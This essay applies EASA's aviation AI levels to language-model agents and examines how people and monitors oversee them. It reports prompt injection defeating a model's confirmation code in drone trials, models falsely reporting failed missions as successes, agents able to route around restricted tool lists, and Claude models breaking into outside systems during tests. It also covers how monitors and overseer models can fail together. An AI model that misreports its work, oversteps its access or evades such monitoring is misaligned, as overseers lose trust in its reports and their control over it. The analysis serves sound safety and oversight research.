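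Ramos Silva and Burke report that Proposed Issue 03, the 2026 consultation draft, treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component whose design process the user can't control. The draft allows such a model at DAL D at most, and only if the model contributes to no hazard worse than a slight degradation. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that no safety claim for an operational system could rest on the model itself. It would have to rest on a separate monitor and a means of stopping the system, both of which developers had assured separately from the model.

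Their drone experiments show why someone might want that separation. They built DroneServer, software that lets a language model fly a drone by calling functions such as "take off". The server checks each command against fixed rules before passing it on. In 110 simulated trials of missions that would have crossed a geofence (a boundary the aircraft may not cross), the models declined 48 and the server blocked the other 62, so no aircraft left its zone.

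A safeguard that relied on the model did much worse. Before carrying out a dangerous command, the server required the model to confirm it by returning a one-time code. Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction in the model's input telling it to cut the motors, a technique known as prompt injection. Models that followed the instruction also returned the code, and the simulated drone's motors stopped. Asking the same model to confirm the command added little protection because the planted instruction was still in its input.

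DroneServer would not meet the draft's conditions as it stands, because nobody has assured its monitor to an aviation standard. But it illustrates a kind of system the draft leaves open, in which a language model may have considerable freedom as long as the surrounding system limits the effects of its errors. The ceiling that Ramos Silva and Burke describe depends on the hazard, so a developer could not avoid it by giving the model less authority. It would also apply to a language model that only advised a pilot on a life-or-death decision.

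The draft excludes artificial general intelligence but includes a rule for general-purpose language models. One way to reconcile these is to consider the job a model is given instead of the model itself. The developer of a model that only sorts maintenance reports can define success and test for it. If the same model had to do whatever a crew asked, the developer could not list every task to test.

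*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes a proposal that would loosen requirements for some systems. Certification has traditionally focused on the harm a failure could cause, with no credit for accidents a system might prevent. Under the draft's "net safety benefit", a developer could have an AI system's required assurance level lowered by one step by showing that the system makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the assurance level could not fall below a set minimum.

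The argument for such a credit is that refusing a useful system also does harm. If a warning system prevents ten accidents for each one it causes, strict requirements that keep it out of the cockpit could make flying more dangerous. But the developer has to estimate the benefit before the system has been used much, when the evidence is weakest. The draft apparently tries to address this by allowing "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to build up a record.

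Net safety benefit might not help language models much. If the credit lowered a function's required level from DAL C to D, the function would meet the limit on assurance level, but the model would still have to avoid contributing to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. A lower assurance level reduces the evidence required but doesn't change the consequences of a failure.

### When a tool needs no qualification

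Aviation organisations also use AI on the ground, for example to draft documents or search for relevant rules. Under the approach EASA presented in September 2026, such a tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified".

Both adverbs matter. Ryan describes Xcert AI, a finalist in EASA's September competition, as a tool to help engineers work through certification and compliance requirements. Suppose a tool of this kind produces a list of the rules that apply to a new component, and an engineer looks up each rule to confirm that it applies. That would catch a rule that doesn't belong on the list, but not one the tool had left out. To find omissions, the engineer would have to compile a list separately and compare the two, which would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

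The test for tools therefore depends on how much users rely on the output, which does not affect the AI level. A system can be Level 1 because its user has full authority, even if that user accepts every suggestion without checking it. Under EASA's approach to tools, this would count as reliance, and the organisation would need evidence that the reliance was justified.

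## At which level would today's tool-using agents sit?

Calling a product an "agent" does not determine its AI level. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that leading AI companies define the word differently. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A coding agent that waits for permission before each command and one that works while everyone is asleep could both meet Anthropic's definition, but they belong at different levels under EASA's rules.

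Six deployments of the same frontier model, each given the problem of the login page that crashes for some users, show how widely such uses can differ. EASA has no authority over websites, so the comparison only borrows its definitions, mainly those in Issue 02. The level does not depend on whether the site sells shoes or books hospital appointments.

### One bug, six deployments

**A chatbot that summarises.** The engineer responsible for the site pastes in 400 crash reports, and the chatbot returns a one-page summary showing that most of the crashes came from one browser and nearly all followed Tuesday's update. The engineer deals with the chatbot directly, which rules out the draft's Level 0. EASA puts sorting and combining information at Level 1A, and the engineer still has to work out what to do.

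An ordinary chatbot would be hard to keep at Level 1A, because the classification covers everything a system can do. If the engineer adds "so what should I do?", the chatbot will answer, and the answer supports a decision. To stay at Level 1A, the developer would need a harness that returns only summaries and some way of keeping advice out of them, because a summary that ends "undoing Tuesday's update would be the quickest fix" is Level 1B.

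**A chatbot that recommends an option** is clearly at Level 1B. The engineer asks whether to undo the update or repair the faulty file. The chatbot recommends undoing the update, and the engineer agrees and types the commands.

The Lufthansa Group discussed a similar tool, a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model, at EASA's AI Days conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025). Such an assistant would be Level 1B if it suggested which repair to try, and perhaps Level 1A if it only found the relevant manual pages.

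**A coding agent that needs approval for every command** would sit below Level 2B. The harness shows the engineer each command and runs it only after the engineer approves, so the engineer keeps full authority.

That leaves 1B and 2A. The case for 1B is that the engineer decides on each command and, according to EASA's note on automatic action, such action doesn't affect the classification at Level 1. But EASA classifies the broadest task on which the person and the system interact, which here is fixing the bug. Across that task, the agent decides which files to search, which explanation to pursue and when to stop, and the engineer checks those decisions one command at a time. This is close to what EASA calls directed control, so Level 2A seems the better answer. The rule that doubtful cases take the higher level also gives 2A.

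The engineer now lets the same agent run commands without approval and watches them on the screen. Ten minutes in, the engineer types "leave the database alone, I'll fix that part myself", and the agent carries on with the rest.

The agent now makes decisions without approval, so the engineer has only partial authority. The engineer can still interrupt at any point, as every Level 2 system must allow. The two have also redistributed their tasks partway through, in ordinary language, as EASA expects of collaboration. This suggests Level 2B.

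There are reasonable arguments for the levels on either side. EASA's automatic landing system also decides without prior approval, and it is only Level 2A, because the pilot can follow each decision and override it. If the engineer can do the same, and the developer has fixed the agent's tasks in advance, the agent could be 2A too. On the other hand, a command that deletes a file may finish before anyone can press a key. An engineer who can't intervene in every action doesn't meet the condition for Level 2, and the system would be 3A. (Whether a watching user really controls the agent is a further question, since the level depends on what the user is able to do.)

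Level 2B also calls for shared awareness of the situation, which is weak in this deployment. If the engineer edits a file in another window, the agent may not find out until it next opens that file. I would count this as a failure to meet Level 2B's objectives rather than a reason to assign a lower level, because the agent has the authority either way.

In an overnight run with alerts, the engineer gives the agent the login bug and forty others, then goes home. The agent can release its fixes to the live site. The harness phones the engineer if the agent tries to delete customer records or if the site starts failing its tests.

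The engineer can step in after an alert, much like EASA's operator who supervises a fleet of drones, so this is Level 3A. It isn't 2B, because the concept of operations doesn't give the engineer the job of stopping commands overnight, and a sleeping person can't intervene in every action. This holds even though the engineer could open a laptop at midnight and stop any command.

The level also depends on where the alerts come from. If the model decides what to report, the engineer never hears about an event that the model misjudges, and so has no part in that decision. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, EASA's 2026 draft describes an oversight system for Level 3 that is functionally and technologically independent of the AI. This system monitors the AI, constrains or overrides it, and alerts the operator. A fixed rule in the harness that catches every deletion command is closer to this than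 an instruction telling the model to alert the engineer if something seems wrong.

A team of agents that runs on a schedule, with nobody watching or receiving alerts, is at Level 3B. For example, a timer starts a lead agent at two every morning. The lead agent goes through the day's crash reports, assigns bugs to other agents and releases their fixes.

Adding another agent to check the work wouldn't change that, because the checker is not an end user. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that the draft allows for "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors in place of a human. That might help a developer meet the AI Act's human oversight requirement, but there would still be no person in the operation.

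To reach Level 3B, the top of the scale, a system must make decisions as well as run without a person. If the same team only compiled crash statistics that fed into no decision, the draft would put it at Level 0, the bottom of the scale, where there is also no direct user.

| Deployment | What the engineer can do | Likely level | Contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that summarises | Read the summary and decide everything | 1A | Yes: 1B if it can also give advice |
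| Chatbot that recommends an option | Accept or reject the advice, then act | 1B | Hardly |
| Agent that asks before every command | Approve or refuse each command | 2A | Yes: 1B if approving each command counts as making every decision |
| Agent that acts freely under watch | Follow, interrupt and redirect | 2B | Yes: 2A if every decision is open to checking, 3A if some actions are too fast to stop |
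| Overnight run with alerts | Override after an alert | 3A | Somewhat: 3B for events that trigger no alert |
| Scheduled team of agents | Nothing during the run | 3B | Hardly, if the agents release their own fixes |

The condition in the last row can affect the level. Suppose the agents work all night on an isolated copy of the code and can't release anything. In the morning, the engineer decides whether to use their proposed fix. The engineer and the system interact over that one decision, so the thousands of overnight commands might count as internal steps, like the runway camera's decisions about pixels. On that reading, eight hours of unattended work could be Level 1B, or 2A if the engineer's approval triggers an automatic release.

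The argument depends on the copy being isolated, because the comparison with pixels fails for any action that has effects outside it. If one of those commands sent an email to a customer, the email arrived hours before the review, and rejecting the fix won't unsend it.

### A product that offers every mode

A software company could sell all six deployments as one product, with a menu for switching between them. Under EASA's highest-level rule, that product would be Level 3B, even when an engineer uses it to summarise crash reports.

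The result is odd in two ways. EASA lists the user's authority at Level 3B as "not applicable", yet an engineer is at the keyboard in four of the six modes. Issue 02 also gives no guidance for Level 3, so a summarising tool that could have qualified on its own would have no route to approval as part of the larger product.

The rule makes more sense for aircraft equipment. A cockpit system has a limited set of modes, its developer designed each of them, and an accident can happen in whichever one the pilot selects, so it is reasonable to make the developer prepare for the most demanding mode. A general-purpose agent with a scheduler will nearly always be classified as 3B, whether a customer approves every command or none, so the level shows only that somebody could run it unattended.

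The seller could try drawing the system boundaries differently, since EASA has the applicant determine what the "system" is, following the definitions used in each area of aviation. The summariser, the supervised agent and the scheduler might then be three systems, each with its own concept of operations and its own level.

This works only if something keeps the two modes apart. If the engineer can switch from the summariser to the scheduler in a menu, it is hard to deny that the system's full capability includes both. The case for treating them separately would be stronger if only the customer's administrator could unlock the scheduler, and stronger still if that version shipped without it. EASA already asks developers who reuse a model to prepare to deactivate the functions they won't need, and one could treat unused modes the same way. The classification would then depend partly on how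 hard it is to change a setting.

### A hazard-analysis assistant at Level 1A

Two 2026 papers place their own language-model systems near opposite ends of EASA's scale. The lower-placed system is HaGen, which drafts hazard scenarios for a safety analyst.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* describes how HaGen works. An analyst names an outcome, such as damage to an airliner on final approach in clear weather. HaGen returns a list of contributing factors and a short narrative that connects them, modelled on confidential reports that pilots and controllers have sent to NASA. The researchers drew 10,000 reports at random and set aside about a fifth for testing. They tried three small language models, with and without extra training, and with and without example reports in the prompt.

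In the preferred configuration, 13% of outputs were invalid, for instance because the scenario led to the wrong outcome or used a factor outside the permitted list. A second version, HaGen+, avoids these errors by using a separate search algorithm to choose the factors, so the language model writes only the narrative.

HaGen's search algorithm relies on a plausibility score that users can also see, and this score complicates the claim to Level 1A. It measures how many of the proposed combinations of causes have occurred in past reports with the same outcome. For each size of combination, the tool calculates the share that has occurred at least once, regardless of how often, and then adds the shares together. Suppose a scenario has two causes, icing and a failed instrument. If each has occurred with that outcome but the two have never occurred together, the single causes contribute 1 and the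 pair contributes 0, for a score of 1 out of 2.

EASA allows a Level 1A system to organise information by some criterion, and a sorted list of scenarios might be no more than that. But the paper also says the tool helps prioritise scenarios. If an analyst has time for only the first twenty, the score influences which hazards get attention. That looks more like decision support, which strengthens the case for 1B.

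Moving up a level might not take the developers much work. The main addition at Level 1B is an explanation the user can act on, and HaGen already links each scenario to the real reports that resemble it most.

### DroneServer at Level 3A

Ramos Silva and Burke judge that DroneServer, the software that lets a language model fly a drone, would "most likely" be Level 3A. An operator types a mission in plain English, and the model carries it out by calling tools from a set of 98, for tasks such as taking off, flying to a point and checking the aircraft's position. The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable while the model decides what to do next.

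The study covers 1,037 scored trials, 1,010 in simulation and 27 with real quadcopters. In the main part, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI flew eight missions, five times each, on two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. One model counts twice because it was tested with its reasoning mode on and off. Six missions were routine, such as flying a 60-metre square, and two were safety tests. Ramos Silva and Burke scored the flights from telemetry and server logs that the model could not alter, and recorded the model's own account separately.

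| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Routine missions, ArduPilot | 8 of 11 models passed at least 90% of trials (range 76% to 100%) |
| Routine missions, PX4 | 7 of 11 models passed at least 90% (range 60% to 100%) |
| Find the nearest hospital on a map, fly there and return | 37 of 51 trials passed |
| Long survey flight with a model supervising | 3 of 9 passed |
| Real aircraft in netted cages | 25 of 27 passed |

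The scores for routine missions are generous because the original scoring ignored how long the aircraft hovered, though one mission called for about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of the target time, because a model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another tool call. When hover time is counted, only one model reached 90% on ArduPilot and three did on PX4.

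Ramos Silva and Burke also reran some failed trials after fixing faults in their own software, but never reran a successful one for the score. Because the same model can pass one attempt and fail the next, they treat the affected rates as upper estimates.

Of the 1,037 flights, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. Server messages contributed to 28 of these false reports. In 5 cases the message wrongly stated that the mission was complete. In the other 23 the message was true but easy to misread, usually "success" when the server had accepted a command but the aircraft had not yet moved. The server did not contribute to the remaining 34 false reports. One model reported its mission complete next to a position reading that put the aircraft 1,209 metres from its launch point.

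These false reports matter for the classification because a Level 3A operator depends on being alerted. In half of the failures, an operator who relied on the model's reports would have been told that all was well.

The geofence, which blocked every attempt to leave the permitted zone, did better because it is outside the model. Ramos Silva and Burke developed DroneServer from MAVLinkMCP, open-source software that has no geofence. When they gave models the same order with each system, to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials with MAVLinkMCP and in none of 110 with DroneServer. However, the geofence does not affect the AI level, because it changes neither the model's function nor the operator's authority. The two systems could therefore be at the same level despite a large difference in safety.

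The system's resemblance to EASA's drone-fleet example supports classifying it as Level 3A, as does the independent layer that checks commands. But the user's authority at Level 3A is "limited, upon alerting", and Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that their server constrains the model without alerting anyone. In the simulations, the harness sent the mission at the start and nothing afterwards, so no person took part in the flight, which is closer to Level 3B.

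The real flights had more human control than 3A requires. A safety pilot stood by with a radio switch that could cut the motors at any moment, although this would end the flight and couldn't correct an individual bad decision. Level 3A probably describes a system that might be built from this prototype, with an operator and working alerts. The software as it ran in simulation would be 3B under the rule about doubtful cases.

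### Why the table has no column for task length

People in AI often measure agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

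METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has turned task length into a standard measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires greater reliability. Both are based on more than a hundred software tasks.

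The test is becoming too easy for the newest models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR (2026) wrote in January that even the revised set had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test can show that its horizon is long but not how long.

EASA's table classifies a system by what it does for its user and how much authority the user keeps, not by how long or difficult its task is. An agent that takes a week to build a new payment system would be Level 2A if it asks for approval before every command, while one that takes ten seconds to delete old customer accounts on a timer, with nobody involved, would be Level 3B.

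EASA also has little reason to consider duration in aviation. An autopilot that holds a course for ten hours isn't more autonomous than one that holds it for ten minutes, because it performs the same function and the pilot has the same control. If the length of a flight affects safety, for example by tiring the crew, the developer can address this in the concept of operations and the safety assessment.

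METR's "length" is the time a human expert would need for a task, not the time an agent spends on it, so it mostly measures how difficult the task is. A model might finish a four-hour task in minutes. In EASA's framework, the ability to do difficult work reliably is a matter for AI assurance. A system that failed more than half of its tasks would have trouble there whatever its AI level. Lassiter and Bent's survey similarly treats autonomy and "temporal coherence", the ability to stay consistent across memory, context and intent, as separate dimensions.

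Longer tasks create more opportunities for error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Real agents do better because they can recover from mistakes. In DroneServer's routine missions, the server refused at least one command for breaking a safety rule or a precondition in 27 trials, and the model still completed 22 of them.

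Recovery from failed commands is hard to fit into a scheme like EASA's, where the developer is supposed to list in advance the tasks a system may take on. On one real flight, the drone was already armed, but the server rejected the model's takeoff request. The model checked the flight mode, then got the drone into the air with a command meant for moving it relative to its current position. This improvisation was harmless and probably what the operator wanted. A longer task gives an agent more chances to improvise, but its AI level would be the same however often it did so.

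## Do long-running agents get the human oversight the levels assume?

A Level 2 system must let its end user intervene in every decision and action. A coding agent on a short job can easily meet that condition. When the agent works for hours, the engineer can still stop it at any moment but may not notice a command that should be stopped.

Suppose an agent runs 600 commands in three hours, or one every 18 seconds. If an engineer needs 30 seconds to read and judge each command, reviewing them all takes five hours. When the agent finishes, the engineer has reviewed 360 commands, and the other 240 have run without review.

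It is unclear whether this agent is still Level 2. The engineer could have stopped any single command but could not have checked them all. Supervised control requires only the ability to stop a command, which favours Level 2B. A system can therefore meet the definition even when its user has little chance of catching most mistakes.

Oversight gets harder when a lead agent starts sub-agents to share the work. If each worked at that pace, a lead agent and four sub-agents would together issue a command every 3.6 seconds. If the harness shows the engineer only the lead agent's summaries, the engineer can shut down the whole team but can't intervene in a particular sub-agent's command. Level 2 would then no longer fit, at least if those commands have effects outside an isolated copy.

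A human can't override an irreversible action once an agent has taken it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 600 actions would include about five. The number depends on the job, since an agent that only edits files may take no irreversible actions and one that answers customers may take hundreds.

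For reversible actions, undoing a mistake can partly make up for noticing it late. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the levels of driving automation to business software, and treats a return to a stable earlier state as the counterpart of a self-driving car's fallback to a low-risk condition. An engineer who finds an agent's bad edit hours later can restore an earlier copy. But if the agent posted a password on a public site, restoring the copy won't make the password secret again.

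In its September 2026 paper, EASA wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats authority as only one attribute of an overseer, and its air traffic control example also covers the overseers' abilities, responsibilities and intentions.

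### Approval by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action by default. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises an Anthropic engineering post. The blog calls manual approval "security theater" because of that figure.

A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that engineers are inattentive. If 93% of the proposed commands were sensible, a perfectly attentive engineer would approve 93% of them. To measure attention, a researcher would have to plant harmful commands among the ordinary ones and count how many the engineer refused.

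Regulators face the same choice of methods. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which are expensive because people oversee AI in many different settings. A checklist could confirm that an agent asks for permission and has a stop key, but not whether a bored engineer would press the key when needed.

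In a 1993 experiment, human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two simulated flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, some of which it missed. People caught far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They caught them well when monitoring was their only task.

An engineer with a coding agent is usually in the harder position, because they handed over the bug to work on something else. A reliable agent may make this worse, since hundreds of harmless requests give the engineer little reason to read the next one carefully. The comparison is limited because a permission request requires a response, while the people in the 1993 experiment had to notice a fault that nothing drew to their attention. The experiment is therefore a better guide to an agent that runs freely while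 someone watches than to one that asks before every command.

### What usage data show

Anthropic's study is the best evidence so far on how people supervise agents in ordinary use. It combines interactive sessions of Claude Code with 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's API, which customers use to build products on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

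| What Anthropic measured | Newer users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

Anthropic interprets the first two rows together to mean that, as people gain experience, they stop approving each action and start watching the agent, stepping in when something needs to change. If so, more automatic approval doesn't mean less oversight.

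That is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt. Switching to automatic approval would therefore raise the interruption rate even if users paid the same attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists. The data show that users are often present and paying some attention,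 but not how often they miss something serious.

Human involvement on the API was also lower for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, where 33% of tool calls had none, compared with 13% for the simplest tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The true gap in oversight could be larger, because Claude, which classified the tool calls, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It could also be smaller, because customers may review the results later in systems that Anthropic can't see.

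Very long runs were still rare. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than roughly 45 minutes in early January 2026, though that threshold had risen from under 25 minutes in late September. The figures are almost a year old and come from one company's products. Nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where tests make it relatively easy to check an agent's work. In law or medicine, checking may take as much expertise as doing the job.

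Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These questions can be valuable because the agent may have information the user lacks about where a task has become ambiguous. But oversight that relies on them depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

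Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says they should focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells the agents that an approval requirement would slow down, but the findings on habit support its argument. EASA doesn't require approval of each action at Level 2B either. Anthropic's proposal still needs a test of whether monitoring is effective, and neither approval rates nor interruption rates can provide one.

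### Tasks and conditions that nobody can list

EASA also relies on limits that the developer sets in advance, such as the fixed allocation scheme at Level 2. Such limits are hard to set for an agent with access to a command line. If the developer lists "run commands" as a task, the scheme is fixed but covers nearly everything a computer can do. The agent can get around a narrower list, such as searching files, editing files and running tests, by writing a script that calls the company's payment system and running it as a test.

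A similar problem arises when the agent finds new tools. Suppose that, while looking for the login bug, it comes across a colleague's program for resetting customer accounts. Using the program might be the quickest way to reproduce the crash, but the developer never asked the agent to use it and may not have known it existed.

The operational domain guides the choice of test data and shows when a system in service has left the conditions that the developer tested. For example, the developer of a runway camera can gather test images in haze, and an instrument can measure visibility while the camera is in use.

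For an agent on the open internet, the operating conditions include the text of any page it might open. A developer can't collect a representative sample of pages that people haven't written yet. The harness also can't confirm a condition such as "this page contains no hostile instructions" until some program has read the page. EASA's draft uses the declared domain as a stand-in for tracing behaviour to requirements, but if the domain is the whole internet, we learn very little from knowing that an output arose inside it.

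One solution is to define the domain by what the agent may do. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, whose levels differ from EASA's, a Level 2 system recommends actions from an explicit, bounded catalogue. A Level 3 system carries out low- or moderate-criticality actions without continuous supervision and refers anything outside its domain to someone else. A coding agent might be limited to one folder and a short list of websites, with no access to payments. The harness can enforce these limits without interpreting the agent's reasons, much as DroneServer's geofence did for drones.

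Such limits serve only one of the domain's two purposes. Confining an agent to one folder reduces the damage from a bad edit, but it doesn't show that the agent's edits are good or identify which situations the developer should test. The limits also make the agent less useful, since fixing some bugs requires editing a second folder.

An agent's actual limits must also match its declared ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An agent's operational domain therefore needs a mechanism to enforce it, and somebody has to test that mechanism.

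### Remote oversight

EASA's 2026 draft offers two forms of oversight for Level 3, where nobody follows every action. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes them as remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts them, and delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring in place of a person. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

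For remote oversight to prevent harm, something has to detect the problem and alert the operator, who then has to understand the situation, decide what to do and issue a command before the harm occurs. An engineer asleep at home might need two minutes to reach a laptop and ten more to work out what the agent was doing, while the agent could delete a table of customer records in less than a second.

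Software agents have an advantage over aircraft here because they can usually wait. A drone has to keep flying or land somewhere while its operator catches up, whereas a harness can hold a deletion command until the engineer responds, normally with a delay of only a few hours. But an alert that holds the action is a request for approval delivered by phone, and frequent alerts could lead to the same habits as approval prompts. If each of forty bugs triggered two alerts, the engineer would get eighty calls in a night.

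The developer therefore has to choose a threshold for alerts. Alerting on every unusual command would exhaust the engineer, and alerting only on the worst ones would let more mistakes through. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* requires an organisation to have enough capacity to handle the flow of referrals, which would help. For an overnight coding agent, this might mean a staffed rota or a limit on how many agents one engineer oversees.

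The operator also has to stay good at a job they rarely do. In a survey EASA published in 2025, aviation professionals worried that human knowledge and skills could degrade if AI took over tasks. An opinion survey can't show how fast this happens, but the concern applies with some force to remote oversight, because the engineer would face mainly the cases the agent couldn't handle, without regular practice on the ordinary ones.

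### Delegated oversight and the meaning of independence

Under delegated oversight, a machine called the operational oversight system monitors the AI. It can constrain the AI and, where there is an operator, also supply the alerts for remote oversight. At Level 3B there is no operator to alert, so the system has to contain the problem by itself.

It is debatable whether this counts as human oversight. People decide in advance what the oversight system should prevent, and they can examine its records afterwards, but no person judges the situation as it unfolds. Guillaume Soudain, who leads EASA's AI programme, discussed an earlier version of the levels in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. He said that none of the cases would "fully escape human oversight", because full oversight of the design phase was mandatory at every level. On that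 view, people can exercise oversight before an operation begins. A critic could reply that a person is needed mainly during the operation, to deal with whatever the designers failed to foresee.

The draft's demand for functional and technological independence is fairly easy to understand for a fixed rule in the harness, because the rule runs outside the model and persuasion can't change its decision. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

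However, fixed rules handle context poorly. Deleting a folder may be routine or disastrous, depending on what is in it and what the user asked for. A language model can take both into account, which makes it an attractive overseer for a coding agent.

Anthropic has built something of this kind in Claude Code's auto mode, which, according to gu-log, has a second AI model approve actions in place of a person. The software developer Simon Willison considers this better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, the kind of attack that got past DroneServer's confirmation code.

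A second model that oversees an agent may not be independent of it. Running the overseer as a separate program with its own permissions prevents the agent from switching it off, which is one part of functional independence. But if both read the same web page, an instruction hidden in it (prompt injection) may mislead them both. Giving the overseer only the user's request and the proposed command would reduce that risk, though it would also hide some of the context that makes a language model useful as an overseer.

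Technological independence is even harder to achieve. Two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and models from different companies may share some too if they were trained on similar data. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful command once in 1,000 steps and its overseer misses one harmful command in ten. If the overseer's misses are independent of the agent's errors, a harmful command gets through once in 10,000 steps. If both fail for the same reasons, the overseer may miss nearly all of them, and the rate stays close to one in 1,000. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, a developer has to test the overseer on commands the agent got wrong, because random examples don't show whether the two fail together.

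EASA would probably be cautious, since Issue 02 gives no credit for pairing two neural networks in one AI component. A language model could still serve as an extra check inside limits that ordinary software enforces. The developer could then argue that those limits make the worst outcomes impossible, and use the model to make less severe ones rarer.

### Whether machines watch better than people

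Even an imperfect automated monitor may do better than a person. It checks the six-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first, can follow every sub-agent, and has no other work to do. Auto mode's 11% should be compared with the share that a person would have let through after approving hundreds of harmless requests, which could easily be higher.

Machines can also review far more material than people can. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. A person who spent a minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review them. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

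The same investigation shows that even a monitor with steady attention can't detect incidents in records it isn't given. An earlier automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, dating from January, in the missed transcripts. A review that finds an incident seven months later can help prevent another, but it isn't intervention in EASA's sense.

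Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, and distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, from blocking interventions, which take effect before or during it. Blocking interventions include isolated environments and classifiers that stop an action. Only these interventions resemble an operational oversight system that can constrain the AI.

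METR reviewed the part of that report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

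Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples in the internal risk report that Anthropic withheld from the public version. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the company disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

METR's review was fairly light, as it relied solely on the internal report and the reviewers did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although METR states that nothing was redacted and that its conclusions did not change. The doubts are still credible without independent tests, because a company has little reason to make its own monitoring look worse than it is.

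An aviation regulator assessing an operational oversight system would want more evidence. EASA advises authorities to consider what audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts may require independent assessment. The most useful evidence about a monitor would come from planting failures in realistic runs, including failures that the agent's own model tends to miss, and counting how many the monitor stops in time. Running the same test on human supervisors would show whether the monitor does the job better than they do.

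## Is autonomy a property of the model or of its deployment?

EASA's AI levels apply to the deployment, because they describe how a system and its user share decisions. Different models can still behave very differently in the same setting. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic ran eight of its models through the same simulated exercise. The share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% to 82% across the models.

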